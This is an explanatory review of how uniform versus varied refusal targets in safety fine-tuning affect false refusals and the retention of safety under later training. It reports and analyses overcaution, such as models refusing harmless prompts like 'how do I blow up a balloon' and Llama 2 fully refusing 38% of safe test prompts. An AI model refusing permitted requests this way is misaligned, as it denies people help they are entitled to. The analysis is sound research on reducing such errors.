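# Diversity of target responses in alignment training and its effect on generalization

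## What a training target is and what "diverse" means

Developers train chat models to refuse requests for dangerous help. In a common method called safety fine-tuning, they collect harmful or borderline prompts, pair each with a safe response, and train the model to reproduce those responses. The prompts usually cover a wide range of topics, including weapons, fraud and self-harm, but the responses usually vary less. Many of them open with some version of "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", and researchers have begun to ask whether this repetition is itself harmful.

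*Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) gives an example from a version of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, that was fine-tuned this way. When asked "How do I blow up a house?", the model apologizes and declines, as it should. When asked "How do I blow up a balloon?", it apologizes again and warns about harm and damage. The second reply is a false refusal, which means that the model declines a harmless request, often one that resembles a harmful one. The phrase "blow up" presumably triggered it. Identical responses in training may have helped make a phrase like that enough to cause a refusal.

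### How fine-tuning scores a response

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in view of the text so far. Supervised fine-tuning, or SFT, takes pairs of a prompt and a target response and adjusts the model's parameters so that the target becomes more probable after the prompt. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, write the usual loss, the quantity that training drives down, as

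$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\frac{\sum_i \sum_j \log p\left(r_i^{(j)} \mid P_i,\, r_i^{(1)}, \dots, r_i^{(j-1)}\right)}{\sum_i |R_i|}$$

Here $P_i$ is the $i$-th prompt, $r_i^{(j)}$ is the $j$-th token of its target, and $|R_i|$ is the target's length in tokens. A token the model gave probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum in the numerator, while a token it gave probability 0.01 adds about 4.6. A text's perplexity is the exponential of the average loss on it, and a low perplexity means the model gives the text high probability.

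The sum includes only response tokens, which programmers call masking the prompt. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the standard reasons for it: the model should learn to answer users rather than write their questions, and training on the prompt wastes training signal and can lead the model to memorize prompts.

The prompt still appears in every term of the sum, to the right of the bar. The model must process the prompt to compute the probability of a response token, and the training algorithm traces the error back to the parameters involved in that processing. So a training pair changes how the model handles "blow up" even though its prediction of those words isn't scored. The change favours using whatever parts of the prompt help to predict the target. A target that explains why explosives in a residential street kill people rewards attention to the details of the request,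 while a fixed apology rewards only enough attention to determine whether to refuse.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* that if masking limits the loss to the responses, measuring the variety of prompts and responses together will hide how repetitive the responses are. They describe the problem with safety data as a mismatch between diverse prompts and homogeneous completions (another word for target responses).

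Chatterjee and colleagues worry more generally that full weight on response tokens encourages a model to overfit common response patterns. They trained 525 models, trying 35 combinations of prompt weight and response weight on each of 15 model-dataset pairs. The conventional setting never gave the best average over five general benchmarks, and the best setting beat it by a relative 6.55% or so. Comparing one setting with the best of 35 inflates the gain, and none of the benchmarks measured refusals. The results make the worry reasonable but provide little evidence about safety data.

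### Refusals and shortcuts

A typical safe response consists of a refusal statement, which declines the request in a short stock phrase, and a rationale, which explains what is wrong with the request. Either can appear without the other. A response can also refuse and comply at once. For example, *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) classifies a reply as a partial refusal if it calls killing time at the airport unsafe and then suggests ways to pass the time there.

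The usual explanation for false refusals borrows an idea from image recognition. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term "shortcut learning" for cases where a model fits its training data through a feature that predicts the right answer there but fails elsewhere. In the paper's toy example, a small network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are always at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: classifying by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by position. Because all three fit the training data, the network cannot learn from that data which rule its makers intended. It learns position, so it does very well on new pictures made in the same way but does no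 better than guessing when the shapes appear in other positions.

The same holds for refusals. If every training prompt with "blow up" in it is harmful, then "decline when 'blow up' appears" fits the data as well as "decline when someone wants to destroy a building". Both rules give the same answers on held-out examples from the same data, so telling them apart requires a different kind of prompt, such as a question about how to blow up a balloon.

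Some evidence suggests that chat models do follow cruder rules. Röttger and colleagues attribute the false refusals they found to "lexical overfitting", an oversensitivity to certain words. They suspect that "killing" occurred mostly in unsafe contexts when Meta fine-tuned Llama 2 for safety, but they could not check because Meta had not published the data. *Navigating the OverKill in Large Language Models* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used the attention weights of two models (the numbers that govern how much each token draws on each other token) to estimate how much a focus word such as "kill" contributes when the model judges whether a sentence is safe. The contribution was much the same in "How can I kill a person?" as in "How can I kill a Python process?" The models were classifying these sentences rather than answering them, so the finding is only indirect evidence about refusals.

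These accounts trace the problem to the prompts, where some words appear only in harmful requests. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) extends the point to harmless phrases inside harmful requests, such as "Can you help me" or "create a video", which training also pairs with refusal. If the shortcut comes from the prompts, it isn't clear that the responses contribute anything to it.

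The hypothesis is that uniform targets make a model generalize worse. To test it, one could train two copies of the same model on the same prompts with the same settings, giving the first copy one target for every harmful prompt and the second copy targets that differ from prompt to prompt. If the hypothesis is right, the first copy will decline more harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, lose its safe behaviour faster under later training, or both. An experiment that changes the prompts along with the responses can't test this.

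*MathShikkha* (2026) studies mathematics problems in Bangla rather than safety, but its design is the right kind for comparing targets. Both training conditions use the same problems, but the target is only the answer in one and worked reasoning plus the answer in the other. Both also use the same masking, so masking can't explain a difference in results. The targets with reasoning are longer, however, and length could affect the results. Nearly every experiment on refusals has this problem.

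### Three kinds of diversity

Making responses "more diverse" can mean several things. The table shows a plain refusal of one harmful prompt, "How do I blow up a house?", and three ways to change that refusal.

| Change | Target response |
|---|---|
| None (starting point) | I'm sorry, but I can't help with that. It is illegal and could hurt someone. |
| Surface | That's not something I can assist with. It's against the law, and people could get hurt. |
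| Structural | It is illegal and could hurt someone. I'm sorry, but I can't help with that. |
| Prompt-grounded | I'm sorry, but I can't help with that. An explosion could kill anyone inside or next door. If you own the house and want it gone, a licensed demolition firm can take it down. |

Surface diversity is variation in wording or style that is unrelated to what the prompt asks. Structural diversity is variation in order, position or format that is also unrelated to the request. We name it separately because a model generates text from left to right, so the opening tokens constrain what follows. Prompt-grounded diversity is variation that follows from the content of each prompt. An easy way to distinguish it from the others is to check whether the response would still work if the user had asked how to forge banknotes. The responses in the first three rows would, but the one in the fourth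 would be absurd.

Information theory puts the same distinction more exactly. Let $X$ be a harmful prompt and $Y$ the target that the dataset's writer would produce for it, if the writer could try many times. The total variety of the targets is their entropy $H(Y)$, and it splits into two parts:

$$H(Y) = I(X;Y) + H(Y \mid X)$$

The first part, the mutual information, measures how much knowing the prompt reduces uncertainty about the target. The second measures how much the target still varies once you know the prompt. If every target is the same stock refusal, both parts are zero. Assigning fifteen stock refusals to prompts at random raises only the second part, as does choosing the position of a refusal statement by coin toss. Tailoring each target to its request raises the first part.

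A small edit to a training target can determine which part of it training strengthens. Kim and Kim wrote pairs of rationales for a prompt about counterfeit money. One begins "Counterfeiting money is illegal" and the other "Engaging in this kind of behavior is illegal". The rest is nearly identical, but only the first names the request. They also built datasets that place the refusal statement first, in the middle or last. The position is always the same within each dataset, so comparing the datasets tests the effect of a different structure, not a more varied one, though writers on the subject often confuse the two.

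All of this concerns the text that a model learns from. A separate and larger literature measures the diversity of what trained models write, and the two are easy to confuse. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) sorts studies of diversity after training by what they measured, from vocabulary to coverage of valid answers, sometimes across responses to one prompt and sometimes across prompts. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) makes perhaps the best-known claim in this area, that models repeat themselves and one another on open-ended requests. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) disputes this, partly because the original compared responses to the same prompt with responses to different prompts, which is an easy test for the claim to pass. Neither of the Hivemind papers tests the effect of uniform targets.

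Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, connect the diversity of a model's outputs to its training data. They followed the open Olmo 3 models through the stages of their training and sampled 16 responses to each prompt. One line of models learned from reasoning traces by two teacher models and lost 62% of the base model's diversity of meaning at the SFT stage. The other learned from a broader mix of sources and was 38% below the base model after its own SFT stage. However, the second line started from the first line's fine-tuned model, so the two differ in more than breadth of data. The study also shows that varied wording does not guarantee varied content. On a story-writing task, the first line's variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 on the study's scale while its variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

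Diversity among sixteen samples for one prompt is also different from diversity among sixteen targets for sixteen prompts. A model could give the same tailored refusal every time someone asks about houses, and a quite different one every time someone asks about banknotes. Its outputs would be highly diverse across prompts even though they had collapsed within each one.

### What else changes when the targets do

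The example in the table's prompt-grounded row is also the longest, the most helpful and the only one that gives a specific reason. Replacing stock refusals with varied ones typically changes at least four things besides diversity, and each could produce an improvement by itself.

Length matters because the formula above averages over tokens. For example, in a training set with 1,000 ordinary answers of 100 tokens each and 250 refusals of 10 tokens each, the refusals supply about 2.4% of the scored tokens. If each refusal were 100 tokens long, they would supply 20%. A model trained on the longer refusals may behave more safely simply because refusals made up more of its scored tokens.

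Quality is harder to separate from diversity. Stock refusals take almost no effort to write, while varied targets usually come from a capable model and are checked in some way before use. The varied data can therefore contain better judgment about what to say, whether or not variety itself matters.

Giving reasons is also separate from varying the responses. A dataset can pair every harmful prompt with the same explanation, which gives the model a reason but no diversity, or with one of a dozen reworded apologies, which vary but give no reason. Experiments that include such cases can separate the effects of reasons and variety. Comparing terse stock refusals with tailored explanations can't, because the tailored explanations add both.

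Targets also differ in how close they are to the model's own style. *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning* (2025) compared ordinary training targets with responses the model had written itself. The self-written responses had very low perplexity, rarely above 2 for a token. Training on them did less damage to the model's other abilities, probably because text that the model already assigns high probability changes its parameters less. Varied refusals often come from a model much like the one being trained, and they may last longer for that reason alone.

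In practice these changes happen together. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, made their varied targets by asking an instruction-tuned model to analyse how and why each request was harmful. That one instruction changes the targets' length, reasons, grounding and perplexity. They acknowledge that their measurements of the training signal do not separate the contributions of length, grounding and closeness to the model's existing distribution.

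### Three outcomes and the tests for them

A change of targets can affect refusal of harmful requests, false refusal and safety retention, possibly in different directions, so comparing models requires more than one of these measures. Röttger and colleagues found that Llama 2, with its original system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation), refused all 200 unsafe prompts at least in part, but also fully refused 38% of the safe ones. An early Mistral model fully refused under 1% of the safe prompts and 23.5% of the unsafe ones.

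Safety retention is how much safe behaviour remains after further fine-tuning on other data. It has to be measured separately because a model can look safe when its safety training ends and lose most of that safety soon after. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) describes models whose rate of unsafe responses rises sharply after fine-tuning on data with no harmful content, sometimes reaching its maximum after as few as 100 examples.

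A response can also be safe without being a refusal, as when a model answers a harmful prompt with a warning and some sensible advice. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) found that models fine-tuned on ordinary instructions generally complied more often than they produced harmful output, so some of their answers were safe but not refusals. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) therefore reports refusal and harm as separate labels.

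Some researchers detect refusals by searching for stock phrases, as Xue and colleagues do for both harmful and harmless prompts. This method makes mistakes even on ordinary text. Röttger and colleagues found that it counted a sympathetic reply about a dead hamster as a refusal because the reply began "I'm sorry to hear". In experiments on diverse targets the errors become systematic, because the search counts refusals in unusual words as compliance. This makes a model look less safe than it is on harmful requests and hides its refusals of harmless ones. Training on diverse targets could then seem to reduce false refusals when it has only changed how they are worded. Using a human reader or a capable model as judge avoids most of these errors.

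Three test sets recur in the experiments:

- XSTest, by Röttger and colleagues, has 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast, most of them minimal edits of the safe ones ("kill a person" for "kill a Python process").
- OKTest, by Shi and colleagues, has 300 safe questions that contain harmful words; GPT-4 wrote them from a list of over a thousand sensitive words, and the researchers checked them by hand.
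- AdvBench, in the description of *ALTSTEER* (2026), has 520 harmful instructions that a safe model should not follow.

*Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) lists OR-Bench, a larger collection of 80,000 prompts, among the tests of false refusal. Röttger and colleagues caution that failing XSTest shows a specific weakness, but a good score does not necessarily show a general strength, because the prompts are short, simple English questions. AdvBench mostly contains direct requests, so a model that refuses them all may still comply when the same request is disguised.

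## What theory predicts from uniform and varied targets

The split of the targets' entropy into $I(X;Y)$ and $H(Y\mid X)$ suggests what each kind of variety should teach a model. A small example with exact numbers illustrates this.

### Three datasets for the same prompts

The entropy $H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)$ is the average number of bits it takes to identify a target. Mutual information compares the probability of a target with and without the prompt, and the logarithm turns that ratio into a difference:

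$$I(X;Y)=\sum_{x,y}p(x,y)\log_2\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(y)}=H(Y)-H(Y\mid X)$$

Moving the last term to the other side gives the split.

Suppose the harmful prompts cover eight equally common kinds of harm, and let $X$ be the kind. Three datasets use the same prompts but different targets. The fixed dataset uses one refusal throughout. The random dataset assigns each prompt one of eight stock refusals at random. The matched dataset also has eight refusals, but each names one kind of harm and is used only for prompts of that kind.

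| Dataset | Distinct targets | $H(Y)$ | $I(X;Y)$ | $H(Y\mid X)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1 | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Random | 8 | 3 bits | 0 bits | 3 bits |
| Matched | 8 | 3 bits | 3 bits | 0 bits |

Identifying one of eight equally likely targets takes $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits. In the random dataset, all 3 bits remain after reading the prompt because it gives no information about the target, whereas in the matched dataset the prompt fully determines the target. Both datasets have eight distinct targets that occur equally often, so no statistic based only on target frequencies, including a count of distinct strings, can distinguish them.

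*Conditional Vendi Score* (Jalali, Ospanov and colleagues, 2024) splits the entropy of image generators' outputs in the same way, because the usual diversity scores mix variety that comes from the prompts with variety that comes from the model. Its aim is to isolate the model's variety, whereas the hypothesis about refusals concerns the variety that prompts explain.

Most real datasets contain each prompt only once, so if $X$ is the exact prompt, every target looks perfectly predictable and even the random dataset appears to carry 3 bits about its prompts. Jalali and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing prompts by similarity. One of their scores expresses variety as an effective number of outputs, which is the product of the variety that remains among similar prompts and the variety explained by differences between prompts. If prompts count as similar only when they concern the same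 kind of harm, the random dataset scores 8 × 1 and the matched dataset 1 × 8.

### What a fixed refusal leaves the model to learn

Fine-tuning cannot push the average loss on the choice of target below $H(Y\mid X)$. In the random dataset this minimum is 3 bits, or about 2.1 nats of training loss, because the prompt gives no information about which refusal was picked. A model that guesses among the eight matched refusals also has a loss of 3 bits, but it can reduce that to zero by identifying the kind of harm the prompt involves. With the fixed refusal, the model only has to decide whether to refuse.

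Deciding whether to refuse requires little information. Kim and Kim used a typical mixture of 1,024 ordinary training pairs and 256 safety pairs. In that mixture, knowing whether a prompt is harmful takes about 0.72 bits of information, and a model needs nothing more to decide when to give a fixed refusal. As with the stars and moons, it can use any feature that separates the two groups in training, even a difference in formatting.

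Kim and Kim describe a prompt as the sum of two signals, its meaning and its surface wording, and argue that stock refusals become associated with the wording. They offer this as a conceptual aid and don't claim that a network stores the signals separately. Their description doesn't explain why training would favour wording over meaning when both predict the refusal, which would require an account of which features a network learns first.

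Hong, Cui and colleagues (2024) give such an account for image classifiers in *Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?*. They analysed a small network that learns to separate two broad classes, such as cats and dogs. Each class has one common feature (ear shape, say) and many subclasses, each with its own rarer feature. With $k$ subclasses, a rare feature appears about $k$ times less often than the common one, so the neurons that detect it strengthen about $k$ times more slowly. The common feature drives the loss nearly to zero before these neurons become strong, which leaves little error to learn from. The network then classifies ordinary pictures correctly but still fails on pictures that lack the common feature, even after long training. If the labels name the subclass instead, the rare feature is as frequent within its subclass as the common one, and the network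 learns both.

By analogy, a fixed refusal is a broad label and a refusal that names the harm is a subclass label. Alarming vocabulary would be the common feature. The analogy fits missed harmful requests better than false refusals. The hard pictures in the theorem lack the common feature, so they correspond to harmful requests in innocent words. A question about blowing up a balloon is the opposite case, since it has the alarming words without the harm. The theorem doesn't cover false refusals because it assumes that anything with a class's common feature belongs to the class. Extending it to them requires the further assumption that a network which has also learned the specific features will detect when they are missing. This is plausible, but Hong and colleagues did not prove it.

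They also ran experiments on photographs of plants and animals, with eleven broad groups as the final task. Pretraining on finer biological labels reduced the error with fewer than about a thousand subclasses, but the benefit faded beyond that. Random labels did worst of all the alternatives. Because these labels correspond to the random dataset, the result suggests that arbitrary variety could be worse than none. The damage would probably be milder for refusals, because a model can guess the wording with a one-in-eight chance of being right instead of memorizing which refusal went with which prompt.

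### Keywords can predict reasons too

Even with matched targets, a model may not learn to recognize intent. If its response depends on the prompt only through some feature $f(X)$, the response can carry at most $H(f(X))$ bits about the prompt. A yes-or-no detector for alarming words supplies at most 1 bit, so it cannot produce the eight matched refusals, but a table of eight keywords can. If "blow up" always goes with a warning about explosions and "counterfeit" with a warning about forged money, the model can fit every target perfectly from the keywords alone.

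A model that learned this table would still refuse to explain how to blow up a balloon, but it would now warn that an explosion could kill people nearby. A model could still learn this shortcut from grounded targets, although the table would have to be larger because each kind of harm can be worded in many ways. Adding harmless training prompts that contain the same words would directly contradict the table, but this changes the prompts rather than the responses.

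Mutual information is also a poor measure of quality. A refusal that repeats the user's question word for word carries as much information about the prompt as possible, but a model can produce it just by copying.

Evidence from older language tasks is also mixed. *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2022) tested whether models rely less on misleading cues if they learn to give human-written reasons along with their answers. The effect depended on the model, the task and the content of the reasons. Larger models within a family benefited more, but with more training data the reasons could make models less robust.

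The position of the information in a response should matter as well. Mutual information adds up token by token:

$$I(X;Y)=\sum_t I(X;Y_t\mid Y_1,\dots,Y_{t-1})$$

Some targets open with "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" and then give a specific reason, which contains almost all the information about the kind of harm. The model still only needs to detect that a request is harmful to predict the opening, and it has already refused once it has written those words. The reason can help only indirectly, by training internal features that the model also uses to predict the opening.

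### Driving and rebound forces

*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) offers a theory of whether safe behaviour lasts, which none of the work above addresses. The theory describes how one small step of fine-tuning changes an alignment score $S$, the probability that the model gives an acceptable response to a prompt drawn from some distribution. In practice, a judge model classifies responses as acceptable or not, and $S$ is the usual percentage of safe responses.

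They build on a formula from Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, for how a training step on one example $u$ changes the model's predictions on another example $o$:

$$\Delta\log\pi(o)\approx-\eta\,A(o)\,K(o,u)\,G(u)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $G$ is the model's error on the training example. The kernel $K$ measures how strongly a step on $u$ carries over to $o$, and $A$ converts changes in the model's raw scores for each token into changes in log-probability. In Ren and Sutherland's demonstration with handwritten digits, training on a 4 also raised the network's probability of "4" for an image of a 9, because the two digits look alike.

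The theory is easiest to follow for responses of one token and an "identity" kernel, under which training on a token directly affects the raw score of that token alone. Let $a_i$ be the probability of token $i$ given that the response is acceptable, $b_i$ its probability given that the response is unacceptable, and $p_i$ its frequency in the new training data. A training step raises each token's score in proportion to $p_i$ and lowers it in proportion to the probability the model already gives it. Working through the effect on $S$ gives

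$$\Delta S\approx\eta\,S(1-S)\Big[\underbrace{\sum_i(a_i-b_i)\,p_i}_{\text{driving force}}\;\underbrace{-\,S\sum_i a_i^2+(1-S)\sum_i b_i^2}_{\text{rebound force}}\Big]$$

The driving force comes from the new data and is positive if the data resemble the model's acceptable responses more than its unacceptable ones. The rebound force depends only on the model's current distribution. When $S$ is high, the rebound force is usually negative and pulls a safe model back, more strongly the larger $\sum_i a_i^2$ is. When $S$ is low, the sign reverses, so the theory predicts that badly behaved models should be easy to reverse too.

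Huang and colleagues define narrowness as the sum of squared probabilities. If every acceptable response opens with the same token, the sum is $1^2 = 1.0$. If ten opening tokens are equally likely, it is $10 \times 0.1^2 = 0.1$.

Suppose a model responds safely 90% of the time and its unsafe responses have ten equally likely openings. The new training data share no tokens with its safe or unsafe responses, so the driving force is zero. If all the safe responses share one opening, the rebound force is $-0.9 \times 1.0 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = -0.89$. If they have ten equally likely openings, it is $-0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = -0.08$. The model with one safe opening therefore loses safety about eleven times as fast at this training step, even though the new data contain nothing harmful.

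However, narrow targets also speed up learning. If the new data consist of the model's own kind of safe response and share no tokens with unsafe responses, the two forces add up to $(1-S)(\sum_i a_i^2+\sum_i b_i^2)$. At $S = 0.5$, the total is 0.55 with one safe opening and 0.10 with ten. In both cases it stays positive until $S$ reaches 1, so this simple version predicts only that a model trained on narrow targets gains and loses the behaviour faster, and gives no reason to expect it to end up at a lower safety score.

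The driving force also depends on $a$ and $b$, which can differ between two models with the same $S$. Huang and colleagues checked this with Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. They trained it to be safe, reversed the training until its safety score returned to the starting level, and measured the probability it assigned to the original safe responses. In one run, the average log-probability per token was −1.38 for the base model, −1.15 for a model with 128 steps of earlier safety training, and −1.04 for one with 1,024 steps. Some effects of safety training can therefore remain after the safety score returns to its old level.

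### Why ten templates are not ten openings

Different refusals often begin with the same words. Huang and colleagues list ten stock refusals they used in an experiment on narrowness and safety retention. Six begin with "I", two with "Sorry", one with "Unfortunately" and one with "Apologies". If all ten are equally common, the sum of the squared first-word frequencies is $0.6^2 + 0.2^2 + 0.1^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.42$, which is equivalent to about 2.4 equally likely first words. The next words add little variety, since four of the six refusals that begin with "I" continue with "'m", and three of those four continue with "sorry".

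In this theory, the opening of a response matters more than the rest. The factor $S(1-S)$, which the full formula recomputes after each token, explains this better than the reason Huang and colleagues give. Once the model has written "I'm sorry, but I can't", an acceptable ending is almost certain, so the factor is close to zero and changes to later tokens barely affect the score. Huang and colleagues point out that the full formula weights each prefix by the probability that the model writes it, and that short prefixes are more probable than long ones. But there are more long prefixes, and the weights sum to one at every position, so early positions get no more total weight than later ones.

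A realistic kernel could make stock refusals narrower still. In the general theory the sum of squares becomes $\sum_{i,j}a_i K_{ij}a_j$, so two openings count as partly the same if training on one affects the other. Suppose there are ten equally likely openings, each with a similarity of 1 to itself and 0.8 to each of the others. The narrowness is then 0.82 instead of 0.1. The 0.8 is invented, but Ren and Sutherland found a hint that form matters a lot. After fine-tuning, their models usually gave more probability to rewrites that kept a target's format and changed its meaning than to rewrites that kept the meaning in new words.

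The theory predicts almost the same result for the random and matched datasets. The full formula uses the overlap between the distributions of acceptable responses to two prompts. With the fixed refusal, this overlap is always 1. If the eight random refusals all open differently, the overlap between any two prompts is 1/8. If the eight matched refusals all open differently, two prompts overlap completely when they concern the same harm and not at all otherwise, which also averages 1/8. Matched refusals count as somewhat less varied if training on one prompt mostly affects prompts of the same kind. The predicted rebound force therefore depends on how varied the openings are overall, and grounding adds no extra benefit.

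### What the rebound theory assumes

The formulas hold for one small step, because they drop all terms beyond first order in the learning rate. To extend them to a whole training run, Huang and colleagues also assume that the kernel stays relatively stable, meaning that the pattern of which examples influence which others doesn't change much during fine-tuning.

They take that assumption from Ren and Sutherland, who checked it directly only on handwritten digits. The size of the kernel changed a good deal in that test, but the ranking of which digits influenced which stayed fairly steady after the early part of training. The same calculation requires too much computation for a language model, so Ren and Sutherland tracked a lower bound instead. More recent work gives the assumption qualified support. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) found that a language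 model's kernel changes during fine-tuning but keeps nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity to the initial kernel above 0.99 in one example. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) criticizes earlier studies for merely assuming that a model stays close enough to its starting point for such approximations. It shows that a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model can keep it close enough, but ordinary safety training may not include such a penalty.

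Huang and colleagues limit their claims to supervised fine-tuning on limited data and leave open whether the theory holds at industrial scale or for preference training. They also acknowledge that measuring the two forces in a large model is not feasible. They therefore describe their experiments, including the one on narrowness, as "consistency evidence", meaning that the models behave as the theory predicts but another cause could produce the same behaviour.

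The assumption of a stable kernel is also poorly suited to studying shortcuts. Hong and colleagues reject kernel models for their problem because the internal features of such models barely change, and their explanation depends on which features a network learns. The rebound theory therefore does little to explain why a model would attend to "blow up" rather than to intent. Huang and colleagues suggest that durable safety probably requires changes too large for their theory to cover.

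### Predictions that separate surface from grounded diversity

Together, the information argument and the rebound theory imply that false refusals should depend on how much information the targets contain about the prompt, especially in the text before the refusal. Safety retention should instead increase or decrease with the variety of the targets' openings, whether or not they relate to the prompt.

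| Targets for harmful prompts | False refusals | Safety retention |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed refusal | Many | Poor |
| Random stock refusals, mostly the same opening | As many as with a fixed refusal | Slightly better |
| Random stock refusals, different openings | As many as with a fixed refusal | Better |
| Fixed opening, then a specific reason | Somewhat fewer | About as poor as with a fixed refusal |
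| Specific reason from the first words | Fewest | Better, if the openings differ |

Five results would count for or against these predictions:

- Rewording a stock refusal at random should not reduce false refusals. Kim and Kim's test with fifteen phrasings makes this comparison, and a clear reduction would count against the information argument.
- Reasons that name the request should reduce false refusals more than generic reasons of the same length. If both work equally well, the benefit comes from length or from explaining at all.
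- Shuffling specific reasons among the prompts should remove most of their benefit. The shuffled dataset contains exactly the same strings, so its length, vocabulary and number of distinct targets are unchanged. Many of its explanations would be wrong, however, and that could do damage of its own.
- Moving the refusal statement after the reason should reduce false refusals even though the content stays the same, because the first words must then reflect the request. It should improve retention only if those first words vary.
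- If a keyword marks each kind of harm in the training prompts, specific reasons should leave many false refusals in place, and the model should give the reason that belongs to the keyword. A warning about explosions in reply to the balloon question would be a sign of this.

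## Measurements of how repetitive safety responses are

The predictions above depend on how uniform real training targets are. Several groups have measured this, but their numbers should be interpreted with care because the usual measures of variety also change with the amount of text and its languages.

### Four measures of repetition

Take four refusals of five words each, ignoring capitals and punctuation:

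- I can't help with that.
- I can't help with this.
- I can't assist with that.
- Sorry, I can't do that.

Token entropy applies the entropy formula to single words or tokens instead of whole responses. "I" and "can't" each make up 20% of these 20 words, "with" and "that" 15% each, "help" 10%, and the other four words 5% each. The entropy is 2.95 bits, compared with 4.32 bits if all 20 words were different.

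An n-gram is a run of $n$ consecutive tokens, and the distinct n-gram rate is the number of different n-grams divided by the total number. The four refusals here each contain four pairs of consecutive words, for a total of 16. "I can't" occurs four times, three other pairs occur twice each, and six occur once. That makes 10 different pairs, so the rate is 10/16, or 0.625.

The type-token ratio is the same calculation for single words, here 9/20 or 0.45. Mean segmental type-token ratio (MSTTR) divides the text into segments of equal length and averages their ratios. The four refusals score 0.65 with ten-word segments and 1.0 with five-word segments, because no single refusal repeats a word. MSTTR can therefore miss a phrase that appears once in every response.

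Self-BLEU measures repetition using BLEU, a machine translation score based on how many short word sequences a text shares with a reference text. It scores each response against the others and averages the results, so a higher value means more repetition. Papers differ in how they make the comparison. *PBBQ* (2025), a test of social bias in Persian, scores each text against all the rest together, whereas *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) compares texts in pairs. For example, if a model gives four refusals, all four word pairs in "I can't help with that" might occur somewhere among the other three, a 100% match, while the average match with each refusal separately is only 50%. Self-BLEU scores from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

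### Length, corpus size and repeated grammar

If a dataset uses each of the four refusals 25,000 times, the token entropy is still 2.95 bits, but the distinct 2-gram rate falls from 0.625 to 10/400,000, or 0.000025. The rate also falls as a collection of ordinary text grows, though less sharply, because common phrases recur faster than new ones appear. *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion* (2026) attributes part of a low distinct n-gram rate to the corpus having 567 texts rather than 200.

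Diversity scores can also depend on the length of individual texts. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* compared news summaries by six language models and found that every score in the type-token family correlated strongly with length. Self-BLEU correlated only weakly with length, but it is slow on large corpora because the number of pairs to compare grows with the square of the number of texts. For about 50,000 instructions, the estimated computing time for self-BLEU and similar scores ranged from 48 to 800 hours.

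Researchers can limit these problems by comparing equal amounts of text. *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* (2025) measured self-BLEU on 1,000 stories from each of two corpora. *SPA* (2026) discarded texts shorter than 100 words and cut the rest to exactly 100. Applying that rule to a safety dataset would remove nearly every stock refusal.

Two measures of word diversity can move in opposite directions even when the amount of text is the same. Srivastava (2026), in *Richness Is Not Evenness*, trained the small model GPT-2 on its own output for nine rounds. In samples of 13,000 words, the final model used 24% fewer distinct words than the original, but its collision entropy, a version of entropy that gives more weight to common words, rose by 0.91 bits. In longer samples, the vocabulary shrank by 43% while the average type-token ratio over 100-word windows (MSTTR)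 rose from 0.746 to 0.841. Srivastava recommends reporting several kinds of entropy at a stated text length, along with a separate measure of quality.

Measures based on words also miss repeated grammar. Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024), in *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, search for repeated sequences of parts of speech. They point out that "a romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class" follow the same pattern but have only one word in common. Similarly, the refusals "I can't assist with that request" and "We won't comply with this instruction" share a pattern but only the word "with". Rewording a stock refusal can therefore raise lexical diversity without changing the template. One way to detect this is to replace each word with its part of speech and measure how much a compression program can shrink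 the result. None of the studies of safety responses below reports such a measure.

### Three safety corpora and a control

Liu and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of safety responses with ordinary ones. They took about 100,000 responses from each of three public sources: WildJailbreak, WildGuardMix and the safety portion of the Tülu 3 mixture, a large open collection of fine-tuning data. The control was 100,000 examples from the rest of that mixture. The table gives their results for responses alone and, in parentheses, for prompts and responses together.

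| Corpus | Token entropy | 2-gram entropy | 3-gram entropy | MSTTR, 50-token segments | Distinct 2-grams | Distinct 3-grams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 9.18 (9.41) | 12.63 (14.89) | 13.52 (15.68) | 0.672 (0.689) | 0.048 (0.066) | 0.408 (0.553) |
| WildGuardMix | 11.11 (12.30) | 15.97 (16.15) | 15.23 (16.37) | 0.637 (0.645) | 0.152 (0.177) | 0.541 (0.593) |
| Tülu 3 safety | 10.05 (11.22) | 14.27 (15.39) | 14.92 (15.04) | 0.659 (0.674) | 0.103 (0.218) | 0.312 (0.539) |
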